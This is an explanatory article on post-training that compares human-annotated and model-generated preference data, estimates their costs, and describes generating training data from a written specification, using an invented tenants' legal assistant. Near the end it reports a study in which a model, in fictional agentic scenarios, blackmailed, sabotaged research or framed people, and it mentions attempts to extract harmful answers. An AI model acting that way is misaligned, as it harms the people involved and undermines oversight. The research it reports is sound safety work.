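# Model-generated data versus human annotation for teaching a model specific behaviours

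## Specifications, demonstrations and preference labels

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, where it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Pre-training gives developers little control over how the model behaves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know that the misconception exists, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Developers therefore follow pre-training with post-training, a much smaller round of training on examples of the behaviour they want. At first, people wrote or labelled nearly all of these examples. Other language models now produce many of them, usually far more cheaply, and developers have to decide which parts of the work still need a person.

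### What a developer has to supply

The work starts with a specification, a written statement of how the model should behave. (A specification in the form of a list of principles is often called a constitution.) In an invented example, version 1 of the specification for an assistant that handles tenants' legal questions has two rules. The assistant answers general questions about renting, such as what a deposit is for or how notice periods work, and it refers every individual case to a lawyer. If a tenant writes that her landlord has kept her deposit, the assistant tells her where to find legal help but gives no opinion on whether she will get the money back.

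To train on this specification, the team needs prompts that call for the behaviour. General questions don't call for a referral, so the prompts must also include individual cases and ambiguous ones ("Can a landlord come in without asking?" may come from curiosity or from a current dispute). A model tends to handle badly the kinds of prompt its training set lacks. For example, InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, sometimes accepted a question's false premise. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, suspect that the training set held too few prompts with false premises.

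Each prompt then needs either a demonstration, which is a response the model should imitate, or a preference pair, which is two responses with a label marking the better one. Demonstrations require someone who can write a good answer, which for tenancy law probably means a lawyer with time to do it. Comparing two finished answers is less work, and Rafailov and colleagues note that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The tenants' team settles on a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs.

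### How training uses the examples

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability that the model assigns to each demonstrated response, word by word, given the prompt. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset. This is the same kind of prediction as in pre-training, but on a small and carefully chosen set of texts. The method's weakness is that a demonstration contains only the right answer, so nothing in the data marks a confident opinion on the withheld deposit as a mistake.

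Preference pairs do contain that information, and there are two common ways of using it. The older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which begins by training a reward model. This is a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

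P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The formula gives 50% if the two rewards are equal, about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 88% if A's is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, the assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. This stage needs prompts but no further labels. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty, scaled by a constant β, that grows as the assistant's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of response, and an assistant that drifts too far from them can get high scores for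 text that no labeller would have liked.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same problem of maximising reward minus the penalty, which has a known solution. The best possible model is the starting model with the probability of each response multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging that solution expresses the reward through the model itself:

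reward = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is very expensive to compute. But both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can calculate directly from the preference pairs:

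loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response])

where each log-ratio compares the new model's probability with the starting model's. Minimising the loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order. As the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, learning from preferences thereby comes to resemble ordinary supervised learning. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

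The difference between demonstrations and preference pairs can be large. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a language model with an openly documented training recipe, found that more supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning made its reasoning model worse. The same texts became useful again when they were paired with even poorer responses and used for DPO, because the contrast within each pair provided a training signal that imitation no longer did.

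A single dataset can supply both demonstrations and preference labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune on the chosen response from each pair, as if it were a demonstration, and then run DPO on the whole pair. The tenants' team can do the same, so its 10,000 pairs also provide 10,000 demonstrations. That size is realistic for such a project, since the top tier of human data in the paper's main comparison is also 10,000 pairs.

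### Where a model can replace a person

Either a person or a model can write the prompts, write the responses or decide which response is better. For example, a model can write prompts from invented tenants with leaking roofs or missing deposits. A model that writes the responses is called the generator. A model that reads two responses alongside the specification and picks the better one is called a judge, and its labels are called AI feedback.

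"Synthetic data" is a loose term. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, applies it to any training data that another AI model at least partly generated, and notes that this is very broad. The definition covers most of what researchers call human preference data, since the people who labelled it were usually comparing two responses from a model. When a paper compares "human" with "synthetic" preference data, people may well have contributed little more than the labels to the human data.

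OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, published in March 2022, shows how much labour early human annotation involved. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, most of which the contractors had also written. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, mainly from customers, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses at a time. This was an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs. A reward model trained on the rankings then guided reinforcement learning on 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. But they agreed with one another on only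 about 73% of comparisons, and to save money the team had most comparisons labelled just once.

Two papers from December 2022 used models to do much of this work. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 example tasks with their labmates and prompted GPT-3 to produce more, ending with about 52,000 instructions and 82,000 worked examples. After fine-tuning on its own output, GPT-3 scored 39.9 on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks, up from 6.8, while a version of InstructGPT trained on human demonstrations scored 40.8. When one of the researchers checked 200 of the examples, only 54% were valid in every respect. Data with that many errors was evidently good enough to teach the general habit of following instructions, which tolerates more errors than teaching a rule about when to send a tenant to a lawyer. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic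 had a model revise its own responses and then judge pairs of responses against 16 written principles, with no human labels for harmlessness. They said this was partly to avoid collecting new human labels each time the objective changed. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because these raters were told to prefer answers that were not evasive, unlike the people who produced the older labels.

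| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses | Who chose the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT demonstrations (Ouyang and colleagues) | Mostly contractors | Contractors | No comparison |
| InstructGPT rankings (Ouyang and colleagues) | Mostly customers | Models | Contractors |
| Self-Instruct (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-3, from 175 human-written tasks | GPT-3 | No comparison; automatic filters |
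| Constitutional AI, helpfulness pairs (Bai and colleagues) | People (135,296 prompts) | Models | Crowdworkers |
| Constitutional AI, harmlessness pairs (Bai and colleagues) | People (42,496) and a model (140,335) | A model | A model, using human-written principles |
| Synthetic pairs of Banerjee and colleagues | A model, given short descriptions of imagined people | A model | A judge, by majority of 32 votes |

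Even in the last row, people chose the task, the models and the instructions to the judge.

Model-made data is now standard in post-training, where *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes it as "particularly well-established and successful". Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning stage, for instance, uses 2.1 million examples, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), compared with InstructGPT's 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's preference data contains 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, another 125,000 labelled by a preset rule, and 10,000 from longer conversations. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, thinks models have largely replaced people in writing demonstrations, but says leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive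 advantage.

### A second version of the specification

Suppose the tenants' team has trained its assistant on version 1 and finds that users are frustrated, because most of them ask about their own case and the assistant always sends them elsewhere. The team then writes version 2, in which the assistant answers individual cases as well as general questions, states how uncertain its answer is, and refers the tenant to a lawyer only when a deadline or an eviction is at stake.

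This seemingly small change affects much of the data, though pairs about general questions mostly remain correct. In a pair about the withheld deposit, the referral was the better response but is now the worse one, unless a deadline is running. Sometimes both of the old responses refer the tenant to a lawyer, and relabelling can't help because neither does what version 2 requires. The new rule on uncertainty could also lead a carelessly trained assistant to hedge when a tenant only wants to know what a deposit is. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to reward humility about what can be known, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions with a clear answer.

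Such revisions are common. The instructions to InstructGPT's labellers changed during the project. Labellers prioritised helpfulness when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The evaluation guidelines listed legal advice among the high-stakes fields where extra helpfulness does not excuse even a small loss of accuracy.

Before commissioning 10,000 pairs, the team has to know what each route would cost. Banerjee and colleagues put the price of a human-labelled pair at roughly 130 times that of a synthetic one for general helpfulness data. The team also has to know whether an assistant trained on synthetic pairs would follow the specification as well, since those pairs can inherit errors from the model that labelled them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while a model's labels are consistent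 but biased, so the same mistake can recur throughout the data. The rule is only approximate, because human labels can also be biased. Bai and colleagues trace the evasiveness of their earlier assistant to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive answers. Finally, version 2 is unlikely to be the last, so the team needs to know how much of the dataset it would have to pay for again at each revision.

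## Estimating the cost of each route

A human-labelled pair is roughly 130 times the price of a synthetic one, but that ratio leaves out much of what the tenants' team would spend. Each route has set-up costs, which the team pays before it has any usable pairs, and costs that grow with the dataset. For a dataset of a few thousand pairs, the set-up costs can determine which route is cheaper.

### What each route pays for

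Both routes need the specification, so the cost of writing it drops out of the comparison. On the human route, the team has to turn the specification into guidelines that annotators can apply, recruit the annotators and train them. Someone also has to answer their questions and settle disputes, which costs more the longer the project runs. The team then pays for the labels, often two or three per pair because annotators disagree, and for audits of the finished work. Roughly:

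human cost = set-up + usable pairs × (labels per pair × price per label + audit per pair) / share of pairs that are usable

Discarded work, the last term, is easy to overlook but can more than double the price. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid workers on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific £15 an hour to classify uses of the word "they" as plural, generic or singular. They labelled 48 examples in about an hour, so 100 labels cost about $41. But many of the workers were inattentive. Hartmann dropped those who scored below chance on the examples that depended on context, then kept only the better half of the rest. That left 18 of the 41 crowdworkers who had claimed expertise in English, which raises the price to about $93 per 100 usable labels. Recruiting by self-declared expertise would not have avoided the problem, since workers who claimed expertise were right 68.5% of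 the time and those who claimed none 69.0%.

Audits are a substantial cost too. circe's essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a friend who writes mathematics problems for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. Other mathematicians on the platform must approve every problem. Outlier advertised $50 an hour, but half of the tasks it assigned were reviews, which paid $25 an hour. If a review takes as long as writing the problem, auditing adds 50% to the labour cost. Outlier also paid nothing for two hours of onboarding, or for problems that the model solved too quickly. A team that employs its annotators directly would normally have to pay for that time.

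Some annotators also have a model do their work, and a team that doesn't notice pays human rates for model-generated labels. Mercor, a start-up that hires professionals to produce training data for AI companies, makes its contractors install time-tracking software partly for this reason. A spokeswoman quoted in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* says the company has caught some contractors handing their work to a model.

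On the synthetic route, the set-up consists mostly of engineering. Someone has to write the instructions for the generator and the judge, build filters for bad output, and read enough samples to find out what is going wrong. The team also needs a gold set, a small number of pairs that people label carefully, so that it can check the judge's labels. After that it pays for computing:

synthetic cost = pipeline engineering + gold set + usable pairs × (generation per candidate / share of candidates kept + votes per pair × price per vote)

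A candidate is a prompt with two responses that the team hasn't yet filtered or judged, and a vote is one reading of the pair by the judge. The formula assumes that the team filters candidates before judging them, so a discarded candidate costs only what it took to generate.

### The price of a synthetic pair

Banerjee and colleagues counted every token (a word or part of a word) that their models read or wrote, and multiplied the counts by the commercial rates of Groq, a company that hosts open-weight models. Their generator was a model with 8 billion parameters, and their judge was the larger Qwen-3-32B. The last row of the table is recalculated from their totals.

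| | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates generated | 214,528 | 154,432 |
| Pairs judged | 105,882 | 110,448 |
| Pairs in the final dataset | 105,128 | 109,639 |
| Cost of generation | $15.56 | $12.64 |
| Cost of judging, 32 votes per pair | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Cost per final pair | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Cost per pair with a single vote | $0.0005 | $0.0007 |

Judging accounts for almost all of the cost, about 98.5% for the helpfulness task. Generation for that task cost only $15.56, even though half of the output was discarded. The order of filtering and judging affects the total more than the discarded output does. If the researchers had judged all 214,528 candidates and filtered afterwards, each final pair would have cost about $0.02 instead of $0.01.

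With one vote per pair, the helpfulness dataset would have cost about $48. A single vote matched the majority in 91.9% of cases on average, so about 8% of the labels would have been different. Labelling 10,000 pairs would cost roughly $5 with single votes and $102 with majority votes, and few teams would accept noisier labels to save $97.

The number of votes matters much more if the judge is expensive. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compares people and models at labelling opinions in text, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens. If GPT-5.2 Pro had read and written as many tokens as Qwen-3-32B did, one vote would have cost about $0.07 per pair and 32 votes about $2.29, more than the estimated price of a human label. The 130-to-1 ratio therefore holds for a cheap judge, but a team that needs a stronger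 one can't assume it.

Comparisons on simple labelling tasks show a similar spread. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, three crowdworkers together cost £0.41 (about $0.55) per example. A self-hosted model would cost at most $0.0025 per example, but GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36. For labelling hate speech in TikTok comments, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that a human label cost $0.083, about 80 times as much as a label from the standard GPT-5.2, which cost about $0.001.

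Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, as early evidence that models can match crowdworkers at a fraction of the cost. The cost advantage was smaller then than it is now. In 2023, comparing two summaries with GPT-4 cost about $0.06, including a second reading with the summaries in reverse order, while Google Cloud's human annotation service would have charged about $0.67, or roughly 11 times as much. Judging by the summarisation figures above, the price of a single reading has since fallen from about $0.03 to about $0.0006, although the 2026 judge is a much smaller model than the best ones available.

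Neither the $0.0102 figure nor the $0.0194 figure includes engineering time or the cost of a gold set. Both depend on a price list from July 2026, and Groq has since changed its prices and stopped listing the models.

### Testing the $1.30

The cost of human annotation is much less certain, because Banerjee and colleagues did not pay anyone to label their training data. They divided the reported cost of an earlier project, at least $60,000, by the number of items. This came to between $1.30 and $1.55 per item, depending on which count they used, and they chose the lower figure.

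The earlier project was an Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which crowdworkers tried to make an assistant say harmful things in conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk received $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. That whole range is above $1.30, and most of it is above $1.60, the highest price Banerjee and colleagues tried in their sensitivity analysis, which started at $1.00.

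A conversation can, however, yield several preference pairs. Most of these conversations ran for one to four turns, and every turn produced a comparison. A worker who completed four turns therefore supplied four comparisons at about $0.38 to $0.48 each, and wrote the prompts as well. At that price, a team that can use every turn might pay about 40 times as much for a human comparison as for a synthetic helpfulness pair, instead of the standard estimate of 130 times.

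Accounting for length would move the estimate in the other direction. Banerjee and colleagues apply the same $1.30 to HelpSteer3, their best source of human helpfulness data, whose examples average 1,052 tokens, compared with 180 in the Anthropic dataset. An annotator paid for their time would be unlikely to charge the same for reading nearly six times as much text. The researchers describe $1.30 as the likely cost of commissioning data of this general type, not what each dataset originally cost.

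It also covers only payments to annotators, leaving out recruitment, guidelines and supervision, just as the synthetic figure leaves out engineering. The workers needed no special knowledge, since anyone can try to provoke a chatbot, but the tenants' assistant needs someone who can recognise when a confident answer about a deposit is legally wrong.

### What experts charge

Rates for expert annotators vary widely by profession and platform. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report from Dagens PS, finds that Mercor offers lawyers $60 to $150 an hour, compared with an average of $31 for AI trainers in general. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing an October Bloomberg report, describes recruiters offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120. AITraining.jobs'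 *The AI Training Rate Card* shows that on 4 December 2026, advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. These are advertised rates, and the average worker may well earn less.

The buyer pays more than the worker receives. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays its contractors over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, while its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June. If both figures are roughly right, clients pay about 1.4 times what the contractors earn.

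The price per pair depends on the hourly rate and how long each pair takes. Ganguli and colleagues found that their workers could complete at least ten conversations an hour. If a lawyer can likewise compare ten pairs of answers an hour, each pair takes six minutes, but this assumption may be optimistic where the lawyer has to look up a statute. The table leaves out the broker's share and all set-up costs. The GPT-5.2 Pro rows are again based on the assumption that the model uses as many tokens as Banerjee and colleagues' judge did.

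| Who labels the pair | Cost per pair | Cost of 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B, one vote | $0.0005 | $5 |
| Qwen-3-32B, 32 votes | $0.0102 | $102 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, one vote | $0.07 | $710 |
| Crowdworker, at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate | $1.30 | $13,000 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 32 votes | $2.29 | $22,900 |
| Average AI trainer, $31 an hour | $3.10 | $31,000 |
| Lawyer, $60 to $150 an hour | $6 to $15 | $60,000 to $150,000 |
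| Civil rights attorney, $400 an hour | $40 | $400,000 |

A label from a lawyer at Mercor's rates costs about 590 to 1,470 times as much as the $0.0102 pair, and one from the $400 attorney costs about 3,900 times as much. But if the legal questions need a judge like GPT-5.2 Pro with 32 votes, the lawyer at Mercor's rates costs only about three to seven times as much as the model. The ratio of human to synthetic cost depends mostly on how expert the annotator is and how strong the judge has to be.

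Despite these prices, the leading laboratories still buy large amounts of human data. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a post on a recruiting firm's blog, cites a TIME investigation for the claim that each major laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-generated training data. That figure is second-hand and is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

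Much of this money seems to go on work that the laboratories' own models can't yet do reliably, so the sums don't show what laboratories pay for ordinary preference labels. Dagens PS describes experts writing legal questions and clinical cases hard enough to make a model fail, then correcting its answer. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a contractor joined a Mercor project where several hundred people wrote ideal answers to questions and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal.

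### Pricing the tenants' dataset

The tenants' 10,000 human pairs cost $13,000 at $1.30 each. The synthetic pairs cost about $102 in total. If the team adds a gold set of 500 items so that humans can check the synthetic data, also at $1.30 each, the check costs $650, more than six times as much as the synthetic pairs. That brings the total for the synthetic route to about $752.

The pipeline still needs someone to build it. Suppose that setting up the synthetic route, including the gold set, costs $10,000 more than setting up the human route. This figure is purely illustrative, but it would pay for about two weeks of a software engineer's time at $120 an hour. The two routes then cost the same when the saving on each pair has made up the difference in set-up cost:

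break-even size = extra set-up cost / (human price per pair − synthetic price per pair) = $10,000 / ($1.30 − $0.0102) ≈ 7,750 pairs

The human route is cheaper below 7,750 pairs. The tenants' team needs 10,000, so using synthetic data would save it about $2,900, much less than you would expect from the 130-to-1 ratio. If the engineering took four weeks instead of two, the human route would be cheaper.

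The price of the synthetic pair hardly affects this calculation. Cutting the votes from 32 to one moves the break-even point by only about 60 pairs. The price of the human label matters much more, and $1.30 is probably much too low for legal questions. If lawyers cost $6 to $15 per pair and the difference in set-up cost is still $10,000, the break-even point falls to about 1,670 pairs at $6 and 670 at $15.

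The gold set would also need lawyers, so its 500 items would cost $3,000 to $7,500 instead of $650. This raises the break-even point to about 2,100 pairs at the lower rate and 1,100 at the higher one. For 10,000 pairs, the synthetic route is still clearly cheaper, because its extra set-up costs are between $12,500 and $17,000, while the lawyers' labels would cost $60,000 to $150,000. A pipeline therefore breaks even on smaller projects when the annotators have to be more expert.

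A pipeline can also be reused. Version 2 of the specification would need new instructions and some new gold-set items, but not a new pipeline, whereas the team would pay most of the cost of a human label again for each pair it had to relabel.

If the team splits its budget between the two sources by dollars, it will get a very lopsided dataset, because human pairs cost so much more than synthetic ones. If it spends 90% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs and 10% on synthetic ones, it gets 9,000 human pairs and about 127,000 synthetic pairs, or 14 synthetic pairs for each human one. Even if it spends 99% on human pairs, slightly more than half of the pairs are synthetic. A team that wants people to supply most of its training examples should therefore choose the number of pairs from each source first, then work out the cost.

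### Speed and scale

Ten thousand pairs at six minutes each come to 1,000 hours of reading. Ten lawyers who can each spare ten hours a week would need ten weeks, not counting audits or second opinions. Simple tasks go faster. The crowdworkers in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* finished each study, of about 2,000 examples with three labels per example, within two days. Students who worked for course credits took several weeks, so using unpaid labour can delay a project.

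Recruitment is often the main constraint with experts. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, says that demand from AI laboratories is three to four times what the company can supply, Dagens PS reports. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a small team that needs tenancy lawyers should still expect to compete for them. Brokers can move quickly once they have recruited people. The contractor in the 凤凰网 report received an offer for her second project on a Sunday evening and had an online introduction 45 minutes after signing. Her first project had paused after she worked on it for two days, and the company cancelled it without warning a few days later. Each task on that project took several hours and then went to other workers for review.

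Models have no such constraint. With 32 votes per pair, the tenants' dataset requires 320,000 judgements and about 125 million tokens of output from the judge. The pairs are independent, so the work can run in parallel, and how long it takes depends on how much computing capacity the team rents. The slow part is building the pipeline. If that takes a month, using models saves little time on the first dataset but a lot on the next.

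The more serious limit is that adding synthetic pairs soon stops improving the model. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments on helpfulness, most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars' worth of data. At about a cent per pair, $400 buys roughly 39,000 pairs, so the useful limit seems to be in the tens of thousands. Beyond that, two of the three models they trained levelled off and the third got worse. They suspect that data quality prevented further gains, since one small model generated every example and one judge labelled them all.

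The raw data offers some support for this. Even when Banerjee and colleagues gave the generator a different persona each time, it tended to reuse a few stock openings and phrases. They discarded any conversation containing a five-word sequence that appeared in more than 5% of the dataset, which removed many of the helpfulness conversations. A generator that writes only about tenancy law would probably repeat itself sooner, because stories about a missing deposit can only vary so much. The team can generate a million pairs for about $10,000, but a great many of them would be near-copies.

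Human pairs were still improving the models at 10,000. Money and time therefore usually limit how far human annotation can scale, while a lack of variety limits a single generator. Using more generators, or more varied ones, might raise that limit at a higher price per pair, but Banerjee and colleagues did not test this.

### Licences and terms of use

A cheap dataset is of little value if the team has no right to train on it. That right depends on everything used to make the dataset, including the prompts. Banerjee and colleagues' judge, Qwen-3-32B, is licensed under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. Their generator is licensed under Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License, which lets developers train other models on the generator's output but requires them to put "Llama" at the start of the name of any such model they distribute.

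The strictest licence condition in their pipeline comes from Persona Hub, the collection that supplied their imaginary people, rather than from either model. Its licence permits only non-commercial use, and they plan to release their synthetic datasets under the same licence. A company that intended to charge tenants for its assistant could not copy the pipeline unchanged, but it could write its own descriptions of tenants, which would cost little and probably suit the task better.

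Licensing also matters for human datasets. HelpSteer3 and the Anthropic data allow commercial use. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit, has no formal licence, and the original posts belong to the people who wrote them. Using any of these datasets would save money on training for general helpfulness, but they can't teach a model when to refer a tenant to a lawyer. If the team commissions its own labels, it can settle ownership in its contract with the annotators.

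OpenAI and Anthropic have both published terms that bar customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. A narrow assistant for tenants might not count as a competitor to a general chatbot, but that depends on the wording, and the terms change. The team should read the current version before generating any data, because a breach could make the entire dataset unusable.

Providers can also change a hosted model during a project, so pairs labelled in March and May may come from different judges. Banerjee and colleagues used only open-weight models partly for this reason. Groq later dropped both models they used from its price list, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can still run them elsewhere.

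## Generating training data from a written specification

Once the tenants' team has models whose output it is allowed to train on, it can turn version 1 of the specification into training data. A generator produces situations in which each rule applies, writes what a tenant might say in them, and answers those messages with the specification in its prompt. A judge checks the answers against the specification. The team keeps the answers that pass, deletes the specification from their prompts, and trains on the resulting examples.

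### One tenant's question, step by step

To keep a generator from repeating itself, developers work down from the specification in stages. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. A model reads the company's constitution and lists the principles that bear on the behaviour. It proposes several types of prompt for each principle and a scenario for each type, then writes the prompt. In the tenant example, the rule about individual cases might yield a tenant describing her own dispute, a tenant asking for a friend, and a general question that turns personal in the second message. With 25 types for each of the two rules, 20 scenarios per type and 10 invented tenants per scenario, the team has its 10,000 prompts.

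In one of those scenarios, a landlord keeps a $900 deposit and blames the state of the kitchen. The generator's first draft of the tenant's message might open with a greeting, give her full name and set out the facts in three tidy paragraphs. Kutasov and colleagues saw this often enough that they added a step in which the model rewrites its own prompts. Their instructions said that people rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot and tend to dump information instead of organising it. After the rewrite, the message might read "landlord kept my whole deposit, says the kitchen was dirty, it wasn't. do i get it back". The other nine tenants can be angrier, more polite or less fluent, or have photographs of the kitchen.

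The generator then writes an answer with the specification in its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. A good answer under version 1 tells the tenant where to find legal help and which papers to bring, without giving an opinion on the $900. The team can also collect an answer generated without the specification. That answer will probably tell her she should get her money back, so it is a natural rejected response for a preference pair. The judge then labels the pair.

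Selecting good answers may not be enough. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where it acts as an autonomous agent and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge, it had resisted misbehaving. This lowered the rate only to 15%. Filtering the transcripts with the company's general-purpose reward model instead worked even less well, probably because that model was a poor guide to such cases.

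Better answers made far more difference. The researchers added instructions about honesty, openness and respect for human decisions to the system prompt while the model wrote its answers, and removed those instructions before training. With these instructions, the answers tended to explain why the model would not do what the prompt tempted it to do.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour after training |
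|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, filtered for the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, answered with the best extra instructions | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data is by far the most efficient, even though it looks least like the test, since the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In the last step of its pipeline, a fresh copy of the model reads the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit that section better. Removing this step raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%, while removing the prompt rewriting raised it only to 2%, which was within the margin of error. For the deposit question, the final rewrite could replace a vague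 "you may wish to seek advice" with an explanation of why the assistant won't guess and where to go instead.

Reinforcement learning depends on differences between a model's attempts at a prompt, so prompts that the model always or never gets right are not worth training on. In *Synthetic Data RL*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) generate questions from only a task definition and retrieved reference texts. The model they want to train attempts each question several times, and they prefer questions that it gets right occasionally. Training on only 500 such questions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a test about consumer contracts by 17.7 percentage points, to 92.4%. The contract questions have yes-or-no answers, which are simple to check. The tenants' team would need its judge to decide whether each attempt passed, but it could still drop most of the prompts that its model already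 handles every time.

The last step before training is to delete the specification from the examples. The generator drew each response from P(response | specification, prompt), but supervised fine-tuning minimises −log P(response | prompt). The trained model learns to behave without the specification as the generator behaved with it, which researchers call context distillation. Kutasov and colleagues found that replacing the specification with bad instructions can reduce misbehaviour more than deleting it alone, as when they put an instruction to pursue goals ruthlessly in front of well-behaved answers.

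Instead of generating training data, a team could leave the specification in the assistant's system prompt permanently. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) compared a system prompt summarising Claude's constitution with small sets of add-on weights trained on about 18,000 conversations and stories generated from the same constitution. In short exchanges, both protected a 4-billion-parameter model about equally well against attempts to extract harmful answers. But when the researchers inserted long passages from old books between the system prompt and the attack, the prompted model did worse than a model with no instructions, while the trained weights kept working. A long document pasted in by a user, such as a tenant's forty-page lease, might weaken a system prompt in the same way.

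### Critique, reasoning or documents

Pipelines differ mainly in how the specification reaches the model. In Constitutional AI (December 2022), it reaches the model only through revised answers and preference labels. Bai and colleagues began with a model that was helpful but would also answer harmful requests. The model answered a provocative prompt, criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and revised it. After several rounds, they fine-tuned on the revisions. The resulting model then wrote pairs of answers, and a judge model answered a multiple-choice question about which one better fitted a given principle. The judge's probabilities for the two options served as the label, which therefore recorded how strongly it preferred one answer. These labels and human labels for helpfulness were used to train the reward model for reinforcement learning.

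For the deposit question, the critique would be that the answer predicts the outcome of an individual case, and the revision would replace the prediction with a referral. This design suits a short specification whose breaches are easy to spot in a finished answer, and produces the preference pairs the tenants' team has planned for. However, the trained model never sees the principles and has to infer them from thousands of examples. If two rules would produce the same labels on most of the prompts, the model could easily learn the wrong one.

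*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, December 2024) describes OpenAI's way of teaching the rules themselves. It applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The generator receives a prompt with the relevant part of the specification and works through which rules apply. A judge with access to the specification discards poor examples, and the developer fine-tunes on the reasoning as well as the answer, with the specification removed. The model learns to recall the rules and apply them while it reasons. Reinforcement learning follows, again with a judge that has the specification. (OpenAI has also scored answers rule by rule, with what it calls rule-based rewards, which matter most when a specification changes.)

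Reasoning of this kind helps when a rule has conditions. Under version 2, the assistant must check whether a deadline is running before deciding whether to refer the tenant, and a written chain of thought gives it a place to do so. The drawback is that the assistant has to generate extra text for every answer, even to simple questions such as what a deposit is.

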